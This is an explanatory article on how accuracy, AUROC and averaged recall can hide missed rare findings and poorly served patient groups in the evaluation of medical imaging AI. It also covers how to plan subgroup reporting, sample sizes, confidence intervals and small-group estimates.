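# How averaged scores hide missed findings and underserved patient groups in the evaluation of clinical AI

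## What an averaged score measures and how it can hide a failure

Medical AI systems take in images, recordings or text about a patient and return a judgment, for example that a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Most of the evidence on how well they work comes from radiology, the reading of medical images. A typical chest X-ray system looks for a dozen or more findings at once. Findings are the abnormalities it is meant to detect, such as fluid around the lung (an effusion), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) or air around a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax). Some findings are actionable, meaning they should change the patient's care. A pneumothorax may need treatment within the hour, while a slightly enlarged heart can usually wait.

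Researchers evaluate a system on a test set of cases that were not used to build it and that already have a recorded answer, either from doctors or from software that extracts it from doctors' reports. They count how often the system agrees with these answers and usually average the results over all findings and all patients to get a single score. Even when calculated correctly, this score can be high while the system misses most cases of one dangerous finding or does much worse for one group of patients than for everyone else.

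### The four counts

In an invented example, a system reads 1,000 chest X-rays, one per patient, and 50 of them show a pneumothorax. Each X-ray falls into one of four cells.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System calls it positive | 40 true positives | 95 false positives | 135 |
| System calls it negative | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 865 |
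| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

All the common measures at a fixed cut-off come from these cells.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of the tested people who have the finding | 50 / 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Recall | share of true cases that the system detects | 40 / 50 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | share of people without the finding whom the system correctly calls negative | 855 / 950 | 0.90 |
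| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of positive results that are correct | 40 / 135 | 0.30 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | share of negative results that are correct | 855 / 865 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy | share of all results that are correct | 895 / 1,000 | 0.895 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and specificity; 0.5 is chance | (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 | 0.85 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of recall and PPV | 80 / (80 + 95 + 10) | 0.43 |

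Recall is the same measure as sensitivity, the usual term in medical papers, and PPV is the same as precision, the usual term in machine-learning papers. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, so the 855 true negatives do not affect it.

Recall uses only the 50 people who have a pneumothorax, and specificity only the 950 who do not, so neither changes merely because the finding becomes rarer or more common. PPV, NPV, accuracy and F1 combine both groups, so they change with prevalence. Because 95% of these X-rays show no pneumothorax, an NPV of 0.99 is less reassuring than it may seem.

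### Accuracy when a finding is rare

A system that answers "no" to every X-ray detects none of the 50 pneumothoraces and gets all 950 other X-rays right. Its accuracy is 0.95, higher than the 0.895 of the system that detected 40 of the pneumothoraces, but its recall is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Always answering "no" gives an accuracy of 1 minus the prevalence, so for a finding present in 1% of patients the accuracy is 0.99.

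Accuracy has this property because it counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. If a patient's true probability of having the finding is *p*, a positive call is right with probability *p* and a negative call with probability 1 − *p*. Accuracy is therefore highest when every patient with *p* below 0.5 gets a negative call, and for a rare finding that is nearly every patient.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often recommend advanced surgery when that probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated correctly. Accuracy would count those decisions as nine errors and one success. The paper calls a measure "proper"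 if, on average, no model can score better on it than a model with the correct probabilities. Accuracy is not proper at most cut-offs that clinicians would use, because a model that understates everybody's risk can score higher than one with the correct probabilities. F1 is not proper either, and it also lacks a sound weighting of false positives and false negatives. It is the only one of the 32 measures reviewed that lacks both properties.

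This effect is easy to find in published results. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis*, compared their own system with several general models on a public collection of 82 head CT scans. For bleeding into the fluid-filled chambers of the brain, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.896 and an F1 of 0. The numerator of F1 is twice the number of true positives, so an F1 of 0 means that the model detected none of these haemorrhages. The best system had an accuracy of 0.947, only five points higher, and an F1 of 0.5. Li and colleagues point out the same problem in their chest X-ray results, where models looked accurate because they defaulted to the negative answer. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its result is weak evidence about current ones, but high accuracy can hide missed cases of any rare finding, whichever system is tested.

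### Why AUROC can look good while recall is poor

Most image-reading systems compute a score for each case, and somebody chooses a threshold, the score above which the system calls a case positive. Every value in the table of measures except prevalence depends on that threshold. With a lower threshold, the same system might detect 45 of the 50 pneumothoraces but raise 240 false alarms instead of 95.

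The most popular summary in this literature, AUROC, does not require choosing a threshold. Pairing every X-ray that shows a pneumothorax with every X-ray that does not gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the X-ray with the pneumothorax has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) as the threshold moves across the scale. The area under that curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

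AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank patients well and still lead to useless decisions. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate this by dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but at a threshold of 10%, even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

Something close to this happened in *MIRROR*, a small student project. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) trained a standard image classifier on 7,200 very low-resolution chest X-rays and tested it on 12,000 others for 14 findings, using the default threshold of 0.5.

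| Finding | Prevalence | AUROC | Recall at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 0.018 | 0.849 | 0.000 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.027 | 0.830 | 0.000 |
| Effusion | 0.121 | 0.827 | 0.143 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.049 | 0.738 | 0.012 |
| Infiltration (hazy shadowing) | 0.175 | 0.660 | 0.110 |

The classifier gave no positive answers for 11 of the 14 findings, and it detected only about 7 of nearly 600 pneumothoraces. The two findings with the best AUROC had a recall of zero, which clearly shows the difference between ranking cases and deciding which are positive. When a finding is rare, a lightly trained classifier reduces its training error by keeping almost every score below 0.5, even if it ranks the cases well. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy therefore blame the threshold and recommend setting one for each finding using separate data. They make no clinical claim for the prototype, and its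 recall should not be taken as typical of products in use.

In the same project, the Brier score shared AUROC's weakness. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not), so lower is better. The classifier scored 0.045, close to the ideal of 0 but only slightly better than a predictor that ignores the image and always returns each finding's prevalence *p*. That predictor has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) for each finding, which averages 0.047 over these 14 findings.

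A better threshold does not always help, though. AUROC is also an average of recall over every possible false-alarm rate, from 0 to 100%, and a hospital can tolerate only the low end of that range. Suppose that 48 of the 950 X-rays without a pneumothorax score higher than every true case, perhaps because they show skin folds that resemble the edge of a collapsed lung, and the other 902 score lower. Each pneumothorax then outranks 902 of the 950 X-rays, and the AUROC is 0.95. But a hospital that tolerates false alarms on fewer than 5% of these X-rays would have to set the threshold so high that the system detected no pneumothorax.

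Real systems are less extreme, but a model with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) tested models that match images to text descriptions for finding tuberculosis in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*. One of their datasets, VinDr-CXR, has 3,000 chest X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals. Radiologists had labelled 164 of them as tuberculosis. The medical model MedSigLIP had an AUROC of 0.829, but at a specificity of at least 95% it found only 49 of the 164 cases, a recall of 0.299. CheXficient, a model specialised in chest X-rays, had an AUROC of 0.878 and a recall of 0.433, though its developers had used VinDr-CXR in training, which probably helped it. These recalls are the best each model could reach at that specificity, because Akhtar and colleagues chose the threshold using the test labels.

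In practice, the threshold has to be set on different data from the data it is used on. When Akhtar and colleagues set thresholds for 95% specificity on one collection and applied them unchanged to other data, specificity stayed at 95% or above in 11 of 16 comparisons. Recall ranged from 0 to 0.451. The recall of 0 came from a general-purpose model, but the three medical models also did poorly, with recalls between 0.167 and 0.451.

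AUROC also averages over kinds of negative case. For a fixed set of positive cases, the overall AUROC is the mean of the AUROCs against each kind of negative, weighted by the number of negative images of that kind. In VinDr-CXR, 2,051 of the 2,836 images without tuberculosis showed no abnormality, and MedSigLIP had an AUROC of 0.918 against them. Its overall AUROC was 0.829, which implies an AUROC of about 0.60 against the remaining 785 images, which showed some other abnormality. Against the 210 images with pneumonia it was 0.331, so the model usually gave the pneumonia image a higher tuberculosis score than the tuberculosis image. A clinic where most patients come in with a cough would encounter this weak performance much more often than the overall AUROC suggests.

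### Averages over several findings

A system that looks for many findings has a recall for each, and evaluators usually combine these into one number in one of two ways. In another invented example, a test set has 1,000 positive cases of four findings.

| Finding | Cases | Recall | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 500 | 0.92 | 460 | 40 |
| Enlarged heart | 300 | 0.90 | 270 | 30 |
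| Atelectasis | 180 | 0.85 | 153 | 27 |
| Pneumothorax | 20 | 0.20 | 4 | 16 |
| All four | 1,000 | | 887 | 113 |

The micro-average pools all the cases before dividing, which gives 887 / 1,000, or 0.89. The macro-average is the plain mean of the four recalls, (0.92 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.20) / 4, or 0.72. Both averages describe the same system, which misses four out of five pneumothoraces.

Pooling is a weighted mean in disguise. If finding *i* has *n*ᵢ cases and recall *r*ᵢ, then

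micro-average = (*n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

and the weight of each finding is its share of the cases. Here effusion has a weight of 50% and pneumothorax a weight of 2%. If the system missed every pneumothorax, the micro-average would be 0.883; if it caught every one, 0.903. The whole distance between a useless and a perfect pneumothorax detector is worth two points. A developer could gain the same two points by raising the recall for effusion from 0.92 to 0.96.

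Case counts reflect how common a finding was in the hospital that supplied the images, or how the researchers assembled the test set, not how much harm a miss does. Researchers can add harm to the formula. If a missed pneumothorax counted as 50 times as bad as any other miss, the weighted recall in the example would drop from 0.89 to 0.55. The factor of 50 is arbitrary, and doctors would argue about the right one, but using the micro-average also means choosing a factor, which is 1.

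Macro-averaging gives the rare finding the same weight as the common ones, which is why the score is 0.72 rather than 0.89. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a milder example, with three categories of 50, 30 and 20 cases and recalls of 90%, 83% and 50%. The micro-average is 80% and the macro-average is 74%. Each case in this example belongs to exactly one category, so every error is a false negative for one category and a false positive for another. The micro-averages of recall, precision and F1 therefore all equal accuracy. Chest X-rays often show several findings at once, so this equality can't be assumed for them.

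A macro-average weights every finding equally, but each weight is small when there are many findings. Suppose that a system looks for 14 findings and has a recall of 0.90 for 13 of them and 0.20 for the last. The macro-average is (13 × 0.90 + 0.20) / 14 = 0.85. With a recall of zero for the last finding, it would be 0.84. A shortfall in one finding's recall lowers the macro-average by that shortfall divided by the number of findings, so the more findings a system covers, the less a reader can learn about any one of them from the mean. A system with a recall of 0.85 for every finding would also score 0.85, but in an emergency department it would miss 15% of cases of the last finding, while the first system would miss 80%.

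Macro-averages also depend on conventions that the reader may not see. In the MIRROR results, PPV is undefined for the 11 findings without a positive call, because the denominator is zero. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy report both a macro-averaged PPV of 0.097, which counts those findings as 0, and a mean of 0.455 over the remaining three. The same classifier has a macro-averaged AUROC of 0.729 but a macro-averaged recall of 0.019, so the choice of measure can also decide whether it looks modest or broken.

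### The worst case for a group of patients

The same reasoning applies to patient groups, meaning patients who share a recorded trait such as sex, age band or ethnicity. If a paper reports only overall recall, how low could recall be in one group?

Let the group make up a share *x* of the positive cases, and let *R* be the overall recall. Overall recall is the weighted mean of the recall in the group and the recall among everyone else:

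*R* = *x* × (recall in the group) + (1 − *x*) × (recall among the rest)

The group's recall is lowest when the rest do as well as possible, which means a recall of 1. Putting in 1 and solving gives

minimum recall in the group = 1 − (1 − *R*) / *x*

and where the result is negative the minimum is 0. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, use this formula in a review of commercial radiology products.

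A system with an overall recall of 84% misses 16 out of 100 positive cases. If 47 of the 100 cases belong to women, all 16 misses could be among them, and recall for women could be as low as 66% (31 / 47). If 14 of the 100 belong to patients from an ethnic minority, the system could miss all 14, and recall for that group would be 0%. This can happen whenever a group's share of the positive cases is no larger than the share the system misses, here 16%. The same applies to findings. Pneumothorax made up 2% of the cases in the four-finding example, so a system could miss every pneumothorax and still have an overall recall as high as 98%.

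Both worked figures, 66% and 0%, come from Walston and colleagues, who set *x* to the group's share of the whole test set. For recall, *x* should be the group's share of positive cases, which differs from its share of the test set whenever the finding is more common in some groups than in others. If women were 47% of the patients but 30% of those with the finding, the minimum recall for women would fall from 66% to 47%.

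This is a bound, not an estimate, because a system would reach it only by detecting every case outside the group, and no chest X-ray system does that. If recall outside the group were 90%, an overall recall of 84% would imply a recall of 77% in the group that supplies 47% of the cases, and 47% in the group that supplies 14%. The formula gives no reason to think that any product behaves like this, and Walston and colleagues say that they do not question the published results. But while the overall figure rules out a very low recall in a group that supplies half of the cases, it is compatible with any recall in a small group.

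### What averages are good for

Averaged scores are still useful, and some of the criticism of them goes too far. Their first advantage is precision. In the four-finding example, the pooled recall is calculated from 1,000 cases, and its 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.87 to 0.91. The recall for pneumothorax is calculated from only 20 cases, and its interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.42. This shows that the system misses most pneumothoraces, but not whether it misses six in ten or nine in ten. With fewer cases, even a failure this serious may be impossible to confirm. Baygin and colleagues point out that in a test set with three positive cases, one more miss lowers recall by 33 percentage points.

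Averages also help to compare systems, and AUROC is useful when the share of positive cases differs between test sets. Baygin and colleagues construct two test sets with the same 100 positive cases and the same spread of scores among the negatives, but with 100 negatives in one and 1,900 in the other. AUROC is 0.934 in both. At the same threshold, recall stays at 68% and specificity at 96%, while PPV drops from 94.4% to 47.2% and F1 from 79.1% to 55.7%. If two systems were each tested on a different hospital's patients, a difference in F1 might therefore reflect the share of positive cases at each hospital rather than the quality of the systems. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC for this reason in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*. They scored chest X-ray models against two sets of labels, one that radiologists made from the images and one from the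 written reports. The share of positives differed between the two sets, so a change in F1 could have come from that difference or from a change in the models' ranking ability.

AUROC measures how well a model separates people with a condition from people without it. Van Calster and colleagues argue that it does this properly and was never a measure of the harm done by errors, and they see "no grounds" for some researchers' claim that it misleads when findings are rare. They recommend reporting it together with a check of the predicted probabilities and a measure of clinical benefit that weighs missed findings against false alarms. They also insist that no AUROC is high enough to call a model useful. It therefore seems sensible to reject a system with a low AUROC and, if the AUROC is high, to go on to check recall at the threshold the hospital will use.

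Finally, a single overall score, chosen in advance, protects against picking out results that arose by chance. Baygin and colleagues consider 50 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 86%, and test each on 200 cases. The best of the 50 can be expected to score 91.2% through luck alone, and the worst would fall short of 86% by about as much. Breaking a result down by finding and patient group creates the same risk. Fourteen findings in six patient groups give 84 separate recalls, many of them based on a handful of cases, and some will look alarming even if the system works equally well for everyone.

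## Choosing the groups to report and the number of cases each needs

Evaluators can guard against such chance results by deciding which findings and patient groups to report, and how many cases each needs, before they see any results. The two decisions depend on each other, because every extra group needs enough cases of its own.

### Findings that deserve their own result

Radiologists already sort findings by urgency. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, describes the American College of Radiology's system, which separates findings that a radiologist should pass on within minutes, hours or days. The College's criteria for passing on a finding, listed in *Analysis of critical report notification from musculoskeletal radiology*, also cover unexpected findings that need no immediate attention but may worsen if nobody acts. For example, a small lung tumour can wait a week,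 but if everyone overlooks it for a year, the patient may lose the chance of a cure.

For each finding, it helps to ask what doctors would do differently if they knew about it, how much a delay would harm the patient, and whether somebody would soon notice it anyway. An old, healed rib fracture rarely belongs on the list of findings to report, but a pneumothorax almost always does, because doctors can drain the air and a delay can be fatal.

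Doctors don't fully agree on the College's categories. In a study by Visser and colleagues that McCoubrie discusses, raters disagreed in 19% of cases. In the same study, 33% of all reports and 46% of emergency reports contained actionable findings. McCoubrie worries that doctors who receive an alert for half of their patients will start to ignore alerts. An evaluation with a very long list of findings has a similar problem, since few of them will have enough cases and readers may overlook an important bad result.

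An evaluation needs a way to settle disagreements about how serious a finding is. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, three chest radiologists independently graded each X-ray on a five-step scale from normal to critical. The majority grade was used, or the mean if there was no majority. Pneumothorax counted as critical, airspace consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) as urgent, and an enlarged heart as clinically relevant. A panel that chooses the findings should probably also include the doctors who act on the reports, because the same finding can matter more in an emergency department than in an outpatient clinic. The developer should not choose alone, since it may already know which findings its system handles badly.

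### Patient groups and imaging conditions

The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, gives a reasonable starting list in its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI: sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, geographic site and the equipment that collected the data. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains that, for some devices that mark suspicious areas on medical images, US rules require the test set to contain enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each, with a confidence interval. These groups include patients with other diseases and images acquired in different ways.

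Many evaluations compare patients only by age, sex and ethnicity, the easiest traits to find in a patient's record. *KAISEN* (2026), a software pipeline for auditing models that predict clinical risk, adds 12 social traits, including insurance, income, education and housing. Its benchmark shows that an audit can include these traits, but it uses synthetic patients, so it can't be used to measure the gaps between these groups in real hospitals.

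The groups to report should also include patients with severe disease. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined forecasts of the course of Alzheimer's disease. The forecasts were ranges meant to contain the true value for a set share of patients, such as 90%. They met their target on average across demographic groups but fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points across groups at high clinical risk. At the 90% target, they contained the true value for only 83% of patients with high dementia scores. An audit by sex, age, education and race alone would have missed most of this shortfall. The result is a reason to check severity, but it isn't evidence that chest X-ray systems fail in the same way, because the study tested forecasts rather than the detection of findings.

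Imaging conditions matter because a system learns the technical quirks of the images it receives. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. Patients too ill to stand have theirs taken in bed, usually with a portable machine and a beam from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. A system might do well on standard X-rays and poorly on the bedside ones that the sickest patients get. Scanner model, hospital and imaging protocol can also affect its performance.

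Combining traits soon produces more groups than any test set can fill. Two sexes, four age bands and four ethnic groups make 32 combinations, and splitting these by two projections and three scanner models makes 192. *KAISEN* uses only three combinations, fixed in advance. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for evaluating medical imaging models, lets the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of traits to combine. A minimum size keeps out meaningless numbers, but it also removes the smallest groups from the results. It seems better to list a small group with its case count and a very wide interval, or with no estimate, than to leave it out or merge it into "other".

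### Why the list should be fixed in advance

An evaluator who has seen the results can almost always find a way to group patients that makes the system look fair, or biased. If recall is low for patients over 75, starting the oldest band at 65 may hide the problem. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing groups to test after inspecting the results, because a difference that stood out by chance will then seem to confirm a hypothesis that nobody held beforehand.

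An evaluation plan should state the findings, the exact boundaries of each group, the system's threshold, the lowest acceptable recall and the number of positive cases needed. Evaluators can still explore the results afterwards, and they sometimes discover a serious failure this way. But they should label any such finding as exploratory and test it on new cases.

### What 20 cases can show

Suppose that a system detects 18 of 20 pneumothoraces in women over 80. Its recall in this group is 90%, but another 20 women would probably give a different figure. The usual 95% confidence interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

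*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the observed recall and *n* the number of positive cases. Here it runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. If the system had detected all 20, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if 20 cases had proved the system perfect.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small test sets with a known true success rate to measure how often confidence intervals contain it. Even with 100 cases, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contained the true rate about as often as stated, even in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes/no outcomes.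 Both works are about testing language models, but the arithmetic is the same for detected and missed findings.

The Wilson interval contains every true recall *r* that would make the observed result unsurprising. It keeps *r* if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, and it calculates the standard error from *r* instead of from the observed share. Solving for *r* gives the two limits:

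(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If the system detects 18 of 20 pneumothoraces in these women, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 70% to 97%, so it may be excellent for them or it may miss three in ten of their pneumothoraces. If it detects all 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%.

When a system misses nothing, the rule of three gives a similar answer. If the true miss rate is *q*, the chance of missing none of *n* cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate upper limit for the miss rate. With no misses among 20 cases, the system could still miss about 15% of cases. With none among 300, the limit is about 1%. Drug safety researchers commonly use the rule for side effects that never occurred in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety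 signals* notes that it also works within age and sex groups. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using it for samples above 30. At 20 cases, it slightly overestimates the limit, which is 14% when calculated exactly.

| Positive cases | 95% Wilson interval if the system detects 90% | Upper limit for the miss rate if it misses none | Patients needed at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
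| 20 | 70% to 97% | 15% | 400 |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | 1% | 6,000 |

All of these figures assume that the cases are independent. An evaluator learns less from five X-rays of one patient than from one X-ray of each of five patients, because a system that misses a pneumothorax in one X-ray will often miss it in the same patient's next one. The simplest remedy is to count patients instead of images, for example by keeping only one X-ray per patient.

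### How many patients a comparison of the sexes needs

Tuberculosis provides a worked example. Walston and colleagues, whose review of commercial products also supplied the formula for the worst case in a group, start from a target recall of 90% and ask for an interval that extends five percentage points to either side. A simplified version of the interval formula reproduces their answer:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 139

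So the test set needs 139 people with tuberculosis in each sex. If 10% of the people tested have the disease, that means about 1,400 patients of each sex, or 2,800 in total. One example study had 1,232 patients, too few even for one sex.

Walston and colleagues applied this calculation to 21 datasets from studies of commercial tuberculosis detectors and concluded that 14 of them may be too small for an analysis by sex. The number of patients needed depended partly on how common tuberculosis was in the dataset. One dataset had 3,047 patients, but only 0.2% of them had tuberculosis, so it would have needed about 85,000 patients of each sex.

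Smaller groups require an even larger test set. If an ethnic minority makes up 14% of patients, getting 139 positive cases from that group at the same prevalence would require a test set of about 10,000 people, unless the evaluators recruit a larger share of patients from that minority.

With 139 cases of each sex, a study can estimate recall for each reasonably precisely, but most readers want to know whether recall differs between the sexes, and 139 cases of each may be too few to detect a difference. The chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If recall were 90% in men and 80% in women, a study with 139 cases of each sex would have a power of only about 65%, and it would need about 200 of each to reach 80%. For a gap between 90% and 85%, it would need nearly 700 of each, which at 10% prevalence means about 7,000 patients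 of each sex. Few existing datasets are large enough to detect a gap of that size, so the absence of a significant difference is usually weak evidence that a system works equally well for both sexes.

### False alarms from many comparisons

A statistical test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm in about one in 20 comparisons where no difference exists. Suppose an evaluator tests each of the 84 recalls from the earlier example against the recall for everyone else. If the system works equally well for all groups, about four tests will still come out significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99%.

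The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 84 must reach a level of 0.06%. The Holm–Bonferroni version, which Sutariya and Petersen use, is slightly less strict. It orders the results from strongest to weakest, compares the first with 5%/84, the second with 5%/83 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests at 5% or less.

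Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces a study's power to detect real gaps. With 200 positive cases in each of two groups, an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90% to 80%. At the corrected significance level of 0.06%, the chance falls to about 26%, so the study would miss about three out of four gaps of this size. Raising the chance back to 80% would take about 460 positive cases in each group. With only five planned comparisons, about 300 would be enough, which is another reason to keep the list short.

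Avoiding needless tests also helps. Comparing each of 32 groups with every other takes 496 tests. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each group once, with patients who differ from it in every trait that defines it. For instance, they would compare women under 25 with men of 25 and over. This takes 32 tests, but it leaves out older women and younger men, so a significant result does not show whether sex, age or the combination is responsible.

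Correcting for multiple tests isn't always the right choice. When an evaluator is deciding which groups need more testing, a false alarm creates some extra work, while a missed gap may leave patients in danger. The evaluator could then use uncorrected results to decide where to collect more cases, and keep the strict correction for public claims that a system is biased. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Enock A.B., 2026) takes a similar view of audits that look for patients for whom clinical prediction models give conflicting predictions. The clearest signal with adequate power came from a broad group of patients with cardiac diagnoses, while the estimates for smaller groups within it were less certain. The paper recommends reporting power and the correction for multiple tests along with the estimates, and using such audits to set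 priorities for further investigation.

### Adding rare cases to the test set

Collecting 139 cases of a finding that occurs in 1% of patients would take about 14,000 patients if evaluators tested everyone who came in. The FDA accepts that a field test may be impractical when prevalence is very low. The alternative is enriched sampling, which means searching the archive for rare cases and including more of them than a hospital would normally see.

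Enrichment can target patient groups as well as findings. For a test set of 1,757 chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen drew 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels (ten diseases and "no finding") from each of five racial groups, or all available cases if there were fewer. Even with 35 cases, a recall near 90% has a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 96%.

If the added cases are typical of the finding, enrichment does not distort recall or specificity. It does distort the predictive values. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation, gives the test results of BriefCase, a device that flags suspected pneumothoraces. The test set had 139 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 480 without, a prevalence of 22.5%. Recall was 94.2% and specificity 90.8%. For any other prevalence *v*, the predictive values follow from these two figures:

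PPV = recall × *v* / (recall × *v* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *v*))

NPV = specificity × (1 − *v*) / (specificity × (1 − *v*) + (1 − recall) × *v*)

| Prevalence | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5% (the test set) | 75% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 35% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 9% | 99.9% |

Three out of four alerts were correct in the test set, but only about one in eleven would be correct in a hospital where 1% of chest X-rays show a pneumothorax. A hospital should therefore calculate predictive values using its own prevalence and ignore those from an enriched test set.

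The recalculation fails if the added cases are unusual. An archive search for reports that mention a "large pneumothorax" would find the easy cases and make recall look too high, while a collection of cases that doctors once missed would make it look too low. According to DiMe, a digital-medicine society, the FDA encourages developers to include challenging cases as long as these do not bias the evaluation. The safest method is to draw cases at random within each stratum and record their probability of selection. If evaluators include every X-ray with a pneumothorax and a random one in 20 of the others, they can count each X-ray in the second group 20 times to estimate the hospital-wide averages.

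A larger sample does not remove bias when the probability of selecting each case is unknown. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed this with 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated for satisfaction. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. As the sample grew, the bias remained and the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. A hospital that evaluates its AI system mainly on cases that drew complaints would have the same problem.

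### Estimates for very small groups

Some groups stay tiny even in a large test set. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and six were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients. Recall is even harder to measure, because it is calculated only from patients who have the condition. If one patient in ten had it, a group of six would have no positive cases more than half the time.

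Structured regression estimates performance in a small group with help from patients who share some of its traits. It calculates the ordinary result for each of the 32 groups, then fits a regression that explains these results by sex, age band, ethnicity and a few clinical facts, such as the number of hospital stays in the previous year. Larger groups count for more in the fit. The model also has a separate term for each exact combination, so it can represent a problem that affects only Hispanic women over 80. A penalty pulls all the terms towards zero, so a term stays large only if the data support it well enough. As the penalty increases from zero, the estimates move from each group's own result towards a single value for all groups. The researchers choose the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

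Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They drew 20 test sets from 73,988 admissions and compared the estimates with the results for all the admissions. Structured regression was much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without becoming unreliable. Two older and simpler methods, which pull each group's result towards the overall mean, were about as accurate but have no standard way to calculate confidence intervals.

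Such estimates mislead when a small group really is different. In a simplified version of the method, the estimate is a weighted mean of the group's own recall and the overall recall. The weight on the group's own recall is *s*² / (*s*² + *d*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the true recalls across groups and *d* is the sampling variance of the group's own result. Suppose overall recall is 85%, *s* is five percentage points, and the system detects three of six cases in one group. The variance *d* is about 0.85 × 0.15 / 6 = 0.021, so the group's own result gets a weight of only 11% and the estimate is 81%. If the true recall in this group is 50%, the method makes a serious failure look like a slight shortfall. If the system had detected 300 of 600 cases, the weight would be 92% and the estimate 53%.

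In speech recognition data, Herlihy and colleagues found that structured regression pulled the groups with the highest and lowest error rates towards the mean. They also caution against reading too much into similar estimates across groups. In the diabetes data, they detected no difference between groups in the share of returning patients that the model missed. The intervals were so wide that they attributed this to the sample size and did not conclude that the model worked equally well for everyone. They tried the method in only two domains, neither involving medical images.

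Newer methods also use cases that nobody has checked. Kawano and colleagues combine a random sample of checked cases with an easily obtained prediction of the outcome for every case. They adjust each group's result for the difference between the predictions in the sample and those in the whole group, then pull imprecise results towards a value predicted from the group's characteristics. They tested this on a language model's answers to 9,324 test questions of 34 types, using about 27 checked answers per type. With a good predictor, the typical error of the estimates fell from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points. Pulling the results towards a common mean, without a predictor, reduced the error very little. Using a weak predictor without first tuning how much weight to give it raised the error to more than 10 points.

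They also developed a way to choose between such methods using only the checked sample, which an evaluator needs because the best method differed between their two datasets. In radiology, the labels that software extracts from written reports are an easily obtained source of predictions. Applying the method to recall would take more work, however, because it estimates an average over all cases in a group, and recall is an average over only the positive cases, which nobody has fully identified.

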